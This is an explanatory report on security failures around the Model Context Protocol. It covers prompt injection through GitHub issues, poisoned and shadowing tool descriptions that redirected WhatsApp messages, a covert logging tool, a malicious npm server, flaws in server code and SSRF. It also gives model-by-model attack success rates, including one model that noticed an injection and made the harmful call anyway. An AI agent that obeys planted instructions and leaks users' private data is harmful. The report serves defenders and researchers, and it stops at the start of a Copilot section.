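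The NSA's account gets two details wrong. It says that the missing controls let "malicious or compromised tools" copy private content into public repositories, but Invariant Labs stresses that the tools were fully trusted and that the hostile text came from an issue, so vetting the server's code or checking its publisher would not have prevented this leak. The NSA also writes of a "lack of granular authorization controls", but fine-grained tokens existed and the setup did not require them.

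The agency's general recommendations include sending outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses and methods. This attack took private text from GitHub and published it there too, so a filter that approves GitHub as a whole would let the text through.

### Whether the user is to blame for a broad token

Because the owner creates the token, the leak could be seen as a configuration mistake. Developers argued about this in July 2026 over a similar attack, which the security company Noma Security named GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes a leak through GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. An outsider's issue on a public repository made the agent read a private repository and post its contents in a public comment.

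MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the published configuration. GitHub's MCP server ran in read-only mode, and the workflow's declared permissions only let it read its own repository. But the researchers had separately supplied a token that also reached the private repository, and a second server could post one comment. That server limited the kind of action the agent could take but did not check the text for private content. GitHub had also built in a network firewall and a scan for suspicious output, but the researchers say a small change of wording got their request past the safeguards.

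Several developers objected that the researchers had broadened the token's access themselves, against GitHub's advice to cover as few repositories as possible. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also calls the workflow over-permissioned. The developers are right about the token's scope, since in both demonstrations a token limited to the public repository would not have given the agent access to the private files.

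But a broad token is easier to create and use. It works for every project without further setup, whereas a narrow one fails when the user asks about a different repository. GitHub advises users in its documentation to grant minimum scopes and to use separate tokens for separate projects, yet the first entry in its list of minimum scopes is "repo", which on a classic token gives access to every repository. GitHub (2025) promotes the OAuth login as simpler and faster than personal tokens. It is also safer against theft because the credentials expire quickly, but this does not limit what the agent can read before they expire. The *Official Technical Assessment* from Defra, the British government's environment department, warns of "scope creep" through the access that users habitually grant on the consent screen.

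None of these sources reports how many agents hold broad tokens. MCP Directory guesses that some real organizations combine such tokens with public issues, which is plausible but unmeasured. The case for blaming users is strongest for an automated workflow, where an administrator knows in advance which repository it serves. It is weaker for a personal assistant, because the owner wants help with whatever comes up and may never have seen a choice between one repository and all of them, so defaults matter more than documentation for that person.

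GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available in November 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents run read-only by default and that separate jobs with their own permissions handle writes. These protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs, so security still depends on how each workflow is configured.

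### What approval prompts add

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the owner of the Pac-Man game had at least two chances to stop the leak. The request to read a private repository includes the repository's name, which is suspicious when the task concerns only a public game. The later request to save the text includes the private details, though the user may have to read a long file to notice them. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that developers can avoid the problem by checking each action.

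Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figures, and DevClass reports this as the researchers' suspicion. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic figures suggesting that the habit is common and grows with use. An agent that reviews twelve issues may ask for a dozen harmless permissions before it asks for a dangerous one, and by then the user is used to saying yes, a problem known as approval fatigue.

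A standing approval can cover much more than the user intends. If the host remembers only the tool's name, then allowing get_file_contents for a file in the game also allows it for every private file the token can open. From then on, the prompts offer no protection against that tool, and how much an attacker can get depends on the token's scope. A user who clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading it is no better protected.

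Approval prompts work better when they are rare and appear only when the risk changes. A host could let the agent read freely in the game's repository and ask the user only before it reads another repository or publishes something. For automated workflows, MCP Directory similarly recommends a person's approval before an agent that responds to public issues reads private repositories, and a review of public posts. It also recommends an alert when a job reads from a repository other than the one that triggered it. Without an approval step like this, an unattended workflow has nobody to answer a prompt.

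The repository owner may not be able to reconstruct a leak from GitHub's records. Defra's *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* says the audit log shows the agent's actions as the user's own. Defra tells departments to keep their own logs of prompts and tool calls on the user's side, and to make read-only mode the default.

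## How a second server exposed WhatsApp messages

In the GitHub case, the hostile text was in an issue that the agent opened. A month earlier, in April 2025, Invariant Labs had shown that hostile text can also arrive in a tool's description, before the agent has done anything. Invariant Labs also showed that this text can change how the agent uses a different server's tools.

### The fact-of-the-day server

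In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer connected Cursor to two MCP servers. One was whatsapp-mcp, an open-source server that links to a personal WhatsApp account and can search, read and send messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

At installation, the user saw a harmless description and approved the tool. The second time the server started, it supplied a different description under the same name. The new description included a rule that WhatsApp's sending tool must send every message to a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy, with the user's recent chats attached as proof of identity. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, the model followed the rule and sent the chats to the attacker's number.

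The agent never called the fact tool. It sent the data through the user's own WhatsApp account, so the app's encryption did not protect it. Confining the malicious server's code would not have helped, because the code only had to supply a tool description. Invariant Labs says the attack can take the entire chat history, but the instructions in the description covered only chats that the agent had already listed, so the amount lost depended on what was in the agent's context.

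Cursor asked the user to confirm the message. The dialog showed an unfamiliar number as the recipient and what looked like a one-word greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, and the user had to scroll sideways to see them. The user approved a call whose contents were hard to see, so the NSA's statement that the data left "without user notice or approval" is not quite right.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. This attack leaked the user's contacts, but it was slightly harder and the researchers had to adapt the text. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions. It reports no success rate for either experiment.

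### Why an unused tool could redirect a message

The host merges the tool lists of all its servers, so the description of the fact tool was in the context whenever the model prepared a WhatsApp message. The protocol does not prevent one tool's description from affecting how the model uses another tool.

The model also has to treat descriptions as guidance to use its tools well, because honest developers use them to explain when to call a tool and which other tool to call first.

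Finally, the approval did not cover the text that caused the leak. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, explains that hosts often identify an approved tool by its name and do not recheck its full definition.

### Poisoning, shadowing, later changes and name collisions

A week before the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had introduced the term "tool poisoning" and described several related attacks. The terms overlap, but they call for different defenses:

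- In its basic form, tool poisoning changes how the model uses the poisoned tool itself. In one test, a tool for adding two numbers got Cursor to read the user's private login keys and pass them along as an extra argument.
- Shadowing is poisoning aimed at another server's tool. In a second test, the adding tool's description redirected all mail that the agent sent through a trusted email server, even when the user had named a different recipient.
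- A "rug pull" is a harmful change to a tool after the user has approved it. The change can be in the description or in the code behind it.
- A name collision occurs when two servers offer tools with the same name. The host may run the attacker's tool in place of the legitimate one without any hostile instruction. An attacker can also use the description to claim that the original is out of date, as *MCPXKIT* (2025) notes.

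The WhatsApp demonstration combined poisoning, shadowing and a later change to the tool. Two weeks afterwards, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a poisoned tool that makes the model forward the whole conversation when an ordinary phrase such as "thank you" appears.

### How often models complied in MCPTox

These demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured its success rate using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. Each test case added one poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the model a harmless request, such as creating a file. The poisoned tool's description contained instructions for a harmful action that one of the server's legitimate tools could perform. The poisoned tool never ran, and the attack counted as successful if the model wrote the harmful call to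 the legitimate tool.

The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497, the figure also given in *MCP-ITP* (2026), a later study that used the same data. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% |
| Phi-4 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
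| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 5.1% |

Attacks that altered one argument of a tool call the user wanted, as in the WhatsApp case, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases on average. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, explicitly refused in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the malicious instruction.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strong for reasoning, which raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of four Qwen3 models when switched on. The evidence for size is weaker, because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 resisted attacks better than the 8-billion one, and the largest resisted better than the second largest. A weak model may also escape an attack only because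 it cannot carry out the extra step.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the test. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded almost every time in *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which used 32 cases, but only 25.1% of the time in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026). Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across several.

### Newer models

The most recent large comparison produced different results for capable models. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They ran 45 attack scenarios through 12 frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The tools actually ran, and the researchers' server recorded whether data reached it.

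Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs overall, but in only 2 of 465 (0.4%) with Claude Fable 5. The rates were 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 44.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 14.5%. But attacks succeeded about twice as often against Mistral Large 3, at 43.7%, as against Mistral Large 2. More capable models are therefore not necessarily easier to attack, though a newer model can be less safe than the one it replaces. Shaikh and Montaruli think that each provider's investment in safety training matters most.

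None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions, and nine of the twelve had success rates between 23% and 26%. The choice of model was therefore the main protection.

The low rates may partly reflect the test, since attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox but only 3.6% here. The scenarios used published techniques, which newer models may have been trained on, and the researchers did not tailor the attacks to each model. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

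Better models also help less against attacks that do not depend on persuasive wording. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied tools that web pages offer to agents. Newer models resisted several of the misleading tool descriptions better than older ones, but attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time.

### A tool that poses as a logger

In the WhatsApp case, a careful user might have noticed the wrong phone number. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that leaves the user's task intact. The malicious server offers a tool that appears to keep logs, and another of the server's descriptions presents logging as a required final step. The agent completes the task with a legitimate server, calls the logging tool, and then answers the user. The logging call sends the malicious server the user's request, the legitimate server's name,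 the data the legitimate server returned, and the agent's answer.

The researchers tested four models with five servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's, on 555 requests. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, the agent made the logging call in 63% to 100% of runs, and the logged fields were 77% to 96% accurate. In the other two, GPT-5 could not write valid tool calls, so its score of zero there does not measure its resistance.

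Task completion changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 working combinations. A developer who checks only whether the agent completed its task would therefore usually miss the leak, although it would be visible in a record of all tool calls. The attack also worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the study did not include the models that resisted best in Shaikh and Montaruli's test.

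Filters performed poorly. One detector missed all 100 hostile descriptions. Another caught 91 of them but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless ones, because ordinary descriptions also contain many instructions. With three other defenses, tested with GPT-4o on GitHub's server, attacks still succeeded more than 55% of the time, compared with 63% without a defense. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner had fewer false alarms, flagging 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, but it caught only 20 of their 45 attack scenarios.

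Hu and colleagues argue that the host should decide whether data from one server may go to another, regardless of the tool descriptions. This would address the leak directly, but they did not test it.

### Whether the user has to install a bad server

Tool poisoning requires the user to connect a malicious server, or one that later turns malicious. For this reason, several vendors do not treat it as a flaw in their software. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all of them. Microsoft replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet servers as they would any other outside service.

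The objection is strong for an unconfined local server, because its code can already read the user's files and a poisoned description adds little. It is weaker for a remote or confined server. A remote fact-of-the-day service has no access to WhatsApp, so a user could reasonably think it harmless, but its description can influence how the agent handles messages that the service's own code could never reach.

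Users do sometimes install bad servers. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a package called postmark-mcp was sending its developer a copy of every email sent through it. The developer had taken code from the email company Postmark's public project and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its own server there and was not involved in the package. The first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of each message.

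This attack used the tool's code rather than tool poisoning. The code added the extra recipient after the model had made its request, so the mail would have leaked even if the model had ignored every hostile tool description.

The scale is uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organizations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643, so the package cannot have had 1,500 downloads in a typical week. Koi's estimate also assumes that one download in five represents a separate, active organization. The company sells protection against such packages and does not identify any victims.

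Koi called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. A few months earlier, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from five registries that accept user submissions. Malicious servers were therefore either rare or rarely detected at that point. The evidence doesn't show which, and the benchmark studies don't help because they measure what happens once a bad server is connected. Neither the benchmark studies nor Koi documents a real theft through a poisoned description.

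### What pinning, registries and separate contexts would stop

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the choice of server less dangerous. The table applies them to three of the cases above.

| Measure | Fact-of-the-day server | postmark-mcp | Hostile WhatsApp message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the description | Stops it | No, only the code changed | No |
| Pin the package version | No, one version supplied both descriptions | Protects users who stay on a clean version | No |
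| Sign the description | No, the author can sign the new text | No, unless users check that the signer is Postmark | No |
| Ask again after a change in the description | Stops it if the user notices the problem | No | No |
| Use a curated registry | Only if reviewers test the server over several launches | Yes, if reviewers check the publisher or every new version | No |
| Keep servers in separate contexts | Stops it | No | No |

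To pin a description, the host stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when the user approves the tool. It checks the description against the hash each time it loads the tool and blocks any change. This takes very little computation, and Shaikh and Montaruli found that all 12 frameworks fetched the tool list at most once per session. But pinning also preserves a description that was hostile from the start. Pinning the package version has a more serious drawback than the added computation, because users miss security fixes until someone reviews the next version. A remote server's version can't be pinned, because its operator can change the code at any time.

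A signature proves who wrote a description and that nobody else has altered it. This helps against impostors if users know whose signature to expect, but someone who signs with their real identity can still publish malicious code. According to Koi, the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a long record of legitimate projects. Signing also requires publishers to manage keys, and hosts have to agree on whom to trust.

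Asking for approval again after each change closes the gap that the WhatsApp demonstration used, but the NSA notes that servers may make small improvements continually, and a prompt for every corrected typo would add to approval fatigue. Showing only the changed words would make the prompts easier to judge, though the user would still have to recognize a harmful instruction. The maintainers of MCP's development kit told Shaikh and Montaruli that the protection against later changes is "host-side review of tool calls". That review depends on the host showing the whole call.

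Registries vary in how much they check. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, warns that some accept servers without verifying the publisher's identity, so a fake GitHub server can appear beside the real one. Their size also makes close review difficult. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) drew on 17 marketplaces, including MCP World, which had 45,340 entries. The NSA recommends that organizations audit server code under their strictest rules and list approved servers in an internal registry. This is practical for a few dozen servers, but employees lose access to the rest, and reviewers have to repeat the audit for each update.

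Separate contexts address shadowing most directly. If the fact tool and the WhatsApp tools never share a session, the fact tool's description cannot affect a WhatsApp message. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, with weather services in one zone and health records in another. However, the agent can then no longer combine the separated tools freely. A user who wants to send a friend the fact of the day would have to copy it into the WhatsApp session, and if the host does the copying, hostile text may come with it.

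The servers also have to be isolated from each other as programs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server that let any program running under the user's account send messages and read the user's files without logging in. Another local MCP server could have exploited this flaw even if its own description never entered the model's context. Version 0.2.1 fixed the flaw.

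## Flaws in server code at Anthropic, Asana and others

The flaw in the WhatsApp server was an ordinary software error. Such errors can have unusual consequences in an MCP server, because the agent's owner relies on the server's code to enforce the limits set in a configuration file or on a consent screen. If the code fails to do so, the agent can access more than its owner allowed, even when every server comes from an honest publisher.

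### The folder limit in Anthropic's Git server

Git is a program that records the history of a coding project. Anthropic publishes an MCP server for it, mcp-server-git, as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to follow. The server runs on the user's machine. If the user names one repository in the server's configuration, the server should work only in that repository.

In *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server*, the security company Cyata describes three flaws it found in an investigation that began with reading the server's code.

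| Flaw | What the code allowed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145, folder limit | Work on any repository on the machine, because the server never compared the requested path with the configured one | A path check |
| CVE-2025-68143, repository creation | Turning any folder into a repository, which the other Git tools could then read | Anthropic removed the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144, unchecked arguments | Overwriting files, because Git treated part of the agent's input as a command option | The server rejects input that looks like an option |

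Together, the first two flaws removed the folder limit almost entirely. An agent with permission for one project could turn the folder containing the user's login keys into a repository and read the keys through Git. A prompt injection in a file such as the project's README could trigger this. The Git server could not send the keys out, so stealing them also required another tool that could.

Anthropic took almost six months to fix the flaws. Cyata reported the first two on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", which usually means that no fix will follow. On 6 July, Cyata sent a second report with the third flaw and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September, and committed a fix on 17 December. The repository-creation tool was removed earlier, in version 2025.9.25, according to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68143*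 (2025), although Techzine dates the removal to December. To address the third flaw, the server now also checks that the agent's input names a real version of the project, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025).

Users of Anthropic's Git MCP server need version 2025.12.18 or later. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. But Techzine warns that servers closely modeled on Anthropic's may contain the same errors, and updating Anthropic's package does not fix those servers.

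### Why a file server made the Git flaws worse

The Hacker News (2026) lists severity scores of 7.1 out of 10 for the folder limit flaw and 8.1 for the unchecked arguments, or 6.3 and 6.4 on a newer scale. Each score covers a single flaw, but the greatest danger came from connecting the Git server and Anthropic's file server to the same host.

The Git server could read and damage files, but it could not write text of the attacker's choosing into a new file. The file server could write such text but could not start a program. However, a Git repository's settings can name commands that Git runs when it processes certain files. An attacker could therefore use the Git server to create a repository, the file server to write its settings, and the Git server again to trigger the command. The attacker's program would then run under the user's account, where neither server's limits applied.

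According to Cyata, the flaws worked on any configuration. That is true of reading and deleting files, but running code required a second tool that could write files. Cyata says most coding editor setups had one at the time, either the file server or the editor's own writing function.

Users could have limited the damage without knowing about the flaws by having the operating system confine both servers to the project folder. This would have blocked access to the login keys whatever path the agent requested, though the project would still have been at risk.

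### Keeping one customer's data from another's

Unlike a server on a laptop, a remote server usually uses one running copy of its software to serve many customer organizations, called tenants. Its code must ensure that each request returns only data that the requesting tenant may see, a requirement called tenant separation. When this separation fails, data can reach the wrong company without an attacker or any hostile text.

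Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organization's data to MCP server users in another. According to UpGuard (2025), the bug was apparently present from the first release. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project information, comments and uploaded files among the data potentially exposed, and gives Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers.

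That number is probably an upper limit. UpGuard says Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server, and there was no sign that anyone had viewed another company's data. Asana still asked customers to review what they had recently accessed and delete anything that wasn't theirs. This is harder when an agent accessed the data, because it may have worked a task from a stranger's project into a normal-looking summary, while a person who opened that project on a web page would probably have noticed.

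The server was offline from 5 to 17 June. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, noted that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. A later case at HashiCorp shows how such an error can arise. HashiCorp makes Terraform, a program that sets up a company's cloud machines and networks from text files. HashiCorp's MCP server lets agents use Terraform with each user's own token.

The Terraform MCP server stored each user's Terraform connection under a session identifier to tell users apart. IBM's *Security Bulletin* explains that in one mode the underlying MCP library did not assign unique identifiers. When a second user made a request, the server could therefore find the first user's stored connection and use the first user's token, regardless of which token the second user had supplied. The Hacker News' *Veeam, Terraform MCP, Django Patch Critical Flaws* (2026) reports that the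 flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

Operators had to turn that mode on deliberately. The default mode for shared servers did assign unique identifiers, but the server checked nothing else, so anyone who obtained another user's identifier could act with that user's token. HashiCorp released the repaired version on 14 July 2026 and disclosed the flaws two weeks later. As of 5 August there were no reports of exploitation. Giving each user a personal token, as TrendAI advises, would not have been enough, because the server could attach the wrong person's token.

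Errors of this kind can also come from the official development kits. GCVE's *GHSA-345p-7cg4-v4c7* describes one in the kit for the TypeScript programming language. Each client numbers its requests from zero, and the server uses the number to find the connection that should receive the reply. The error could occur if a developer let several clients share one transport, the object that handles connections. Clients from two companies could then both have a request number 3 open at once, and one company could receive the other's answer.

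On 20 October 2026 the kit's maintainers published five more security notices, which KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) summarizes. One again concerns replies that reach the wrong client, and another concerns servers that accept tokens issued for a different service. To fix three of the five flaws, developers must change their own code or settings as well as install the new version. A company therefore can't tell from the version number alone whether a supplier has fixed its server.

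### Making a server fetch the wrong address

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider uses a server's position in a network to reach a system they cannot contact directly. Suppose a company runs an MCP server with a tool that fetches web pages. The company's payroll system rejects requests from the internet but accepts them from machines inside the company network, including this server. An attacker uses text to persuade the agent to fetch the payroll system's address. The server makes the request, and the payroll page enters the agent's context.

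On rented cloud machines, SSRF can also expose credentials, because many of these machines can contact an internal address that supplies keys for the cloud account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65056* (2026) describes a web-research server that checked only whether an address used a web protocol, not where it led. An agent could therefore load internal pages, including credentials, into its context.

In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organizations had repaired SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all of the flaws.

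Google's server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, checked the agent's input but followed redirects, which are replies that send a request on to another address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a crafted path could therefore lead the server to an internal system. JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two fetching tools. One checked addresses against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses, so JPMorgan's developers introduced the flaw when they added a feature.

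A second flaw in Google's toolbox put sensitive data at more direct risk. One tool retrieved health records a page at a time and took the address of the next page from the tool call. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) explains that the server attached an access token to every such request, even when the address belonged to an outside party. Depending on the configuration, that party would receive either the user's token or a broader one belonging to the server's operator. They could then use it to access health records and other Google cloud services without going through the agent.

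Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all make the same mistake. The five repairs fit that prediction, but they are weak evidence that MCP itself causes the flaw. SSRF is an old problem in web software, Mohiuddin was looking for it, and the article gives no count of the servers that passed the same tests. Google published its own notice and credited Mohiuddin, but Mohiuddin is the source for the JPMorgan and Weaviate repairs. Mohiuddin also says five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have unresolved findings.

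In *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, the same researcher (Syed, 2026) explains why blocking a few forbidden addresses isn't enough. A harmless-looking domain name can point to a public machine when the server checks it and to an internal one moments later. Syed therefore recommends checking the IP address when the server connects and ignoring redirects by default. Operators should also restrict the server's network access through the operating system, which still helps if the developer's check contains an error.

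### Checks that cover only part of the input

In several of these cases the developers had anticipated the danger but left one route unchecked, as JPMorgan's did with its second tool. HashiCorp's server rejected a caller's Terraform address in one part of a request but accepted it in another. Anyone who could reach the server could make it send its own token to an outside machine.

The same pattern appears in servers that connect agents to databases. For *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, researchers at the internet company Akamai used an AI-supported tool to review about 300 official MCP servers. The server for Apache Doris, a database for analyzing large amounts of data, checked each user's login and then the text of the query, but not the database name that came with it. The code placed this name in front of the query, so an attacker could submit a complete command as the name. The checker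 examined only the first part of the combined text.

A server for another database, Apache Pinot, accepted any query that began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. This rule did not limit which tables an agent could read. The server also had no login when it was accessible over a network. Its maintainers added an optional login two weeks after Akamai contacted them. Apache fixed the Doris server in about a month. Alibaba declined to fix a server that could reveal the structure of a company's database tables to anyone who could reach it.

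Akamai calls these three servers representative but does not say how many of the others had flaws, so its review gives no failure rate. A database account with narrow permissions would have limited the damage in the Doris and Pinot cases. If the account could read only two tables, the database would have blocked access to the rest, even if the MCP server failed to check the query properly.

### Whether launching a local server is a flaw

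In April 2026, a dispute began over whether a basic function of MCP's official development kits was a flaw. To start a local server, a host uses the kit to run a command from its configuration, such as one that starts a Python program. The kit then tries to exchange MCP messages with the program. If the program is not an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but the command has already run.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that this design is a vulnerability at the root of the whole protocol. The function is harmless as long as the application's developer writes the command. The danger arises when an application takes the command from someone else's input, and OX, which sells security software, found several that did:

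- LangFlow, a program for building agents, let anyone who could reach it add a local server without logging in, and so run any command. OX found more than 915 copies on the public internet.
- Letta, an agent platform, showed only remote connections on its settings page, but the software behind the page accepted local ones too. A logged-in user could run commands on the company's production machines.
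- In Windsurf, a code editor, the agent could edit the list of MCP servers. A prompt injection could add an entry whose command ran immediately, without the user seeing the change.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* gives OX's estimates of potential exposure, which are more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total. OX demonstrated the attack on six live services, but the 200,000 is not a count of systems that an attacker could take over, because a kit's download count doesn't show how many applications pass a stranger's input to the launching function.

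Anthropic called the behavior expected and declined to change the protocol. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes its statement that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer fits a person editing a configuration file on a laptop, but not LangFlow, where a stranger supplied the command and no user had to approve it. OX also says Windsurf did not show the user the change.

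Anthropic's other argument, that checking the input is the application developer's job, is stronger. A function for starting programs has to run the commands it is given, and the kit cannot detect whether a command came from the developer or from a stranger. Most programming languages have a similar function, and programmers generally blame the application when it passes untrusted text to one. LangChain, which makes a widely used library for building agents, also told OX that the behavior was expected.

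OX replies that "developers are not security engineers" and that thousands of them should not each have to discover the same danger. It suggests that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from those. Alternatively, the kit could run arbitrary commands only if developers set an option whose name makes the danger obvious.

The details of such a list matter. The developers of Flowise, another agent-building program, had permitted only certain programs and removed special characters, but OX got around this in one step because a permitted program could itself run other commands. A list of complete commands, including their arguments, would be safer, but users could then add only servers that the developer had foreseen. The warning option would be less of a burden. Some developers would no doubt set it without thinking, but it would alert others at the point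 where the developers of several products went wrong.

Anthropic is right that the errors were in the applications, and OX has a good case that a safer default would have prevented some of them. Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with local launching, but the code doesn't warn developers.

### What audits find and miss

An organization can inspect a server before connecting it, either by reading its code (static analysis) or by running it and watching what it does (dynamic analysis). *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that does both. The static part searches code and tool descriptions for signs of risky abilities, such as running commands. The dynamic part starts the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile input, and records which files, programs and network connections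 it uses.

Dynamic analysis flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers, while static analysis flagged only the two written in Python. The static analyzer supports only Python, and the other seven servers were written in JavaScript, so the gap is little evidence of how the two methods compare in general.

The nine-out-of-nine result should also be interpreted with care, because five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their planted weaknesses ranged from hostile instructions to outdated software packages. The program had probably reacted to something these servers had in common rather than to each weakness. Huang and colleagues did not run the dynamic test on harmless servers, so its rate of false alarms is unknown. In a separate test on 491 examples from MCPTox, the static part flagged 367 (74.7%), but it rated 92.3% of the results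 as low risk.

Another scanner, Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, did worse on a broader test. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. mcp-scan detected four, all of which had poisoned tool descriptions.

The largest of these tests for flaws in server code dates from October 2026. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) started with 13,875 catalogue entries and ended with 273 servers that they could install and on which at least one tool call succeeded. Their program, also called ToFu, uses each tool's description to work out what the tool's input should mean. If the description mentions a file in the user's workspace, the program tries paths outside the workspace and records which files the tool opens. A language model helps choose the tests but does not decide whether a tool has failed.

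ToFu found 508 possible flaws. The researchers checked them by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers (43% of those tested).

| Kind of flaw | Number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool repeats hostile text that could run as code on a web page |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool opens files outside its permitted folder |
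| Log injection | 58 | An attacker adds false lines to the server's records |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address it should not |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool passes out sensitive data |
| Command injection | 3 | The attacker's text runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Data stays on the disk after the task |

Path traversal, request forgery, exfiltration and command injection most directly affect what an agent can reach, but they account for only 79 of the 253 flaws (31%), so the total is a poor measure of how many servers would expose private files. Some of the failures were still drastic. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened, both on the researchers' own machine.

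Scanners also disagree about which servers are faulty. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the same 273 servers and flagged 119, almost as many as ToFu, but only 71 servers were on both lists. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. One scanner reported a successful attack on a server for AppleScript, a language for controlling Apple computers, because the server ran a script that read a system file. ToFu did not report this as a flaw because the server is meant to run scripts.

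Ananto and colleagues probably missed many flaws in servers that connect to business systems, because most tools on such servers do nothing useful without an account. On a server for Google's office programs, only one tool worked, since the researchers had not connected a Google account. On a server for the web publishing system Sitecore, ToFu ran all 123 tools, but all except one failed at login. A company that relies on such a server would have to repeat the test with its own account, preferably one without real data.

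## Microsoft 365 Copilot and company-wide search

The bug in Asana's server could have shown one company's data to another. An assistant that searches a whole company's data also has to leave out, each time an employee asks a question, anything that employee isn't allowed to see. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, relies on the permissions the company has already set.

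### How Copilot finds a document

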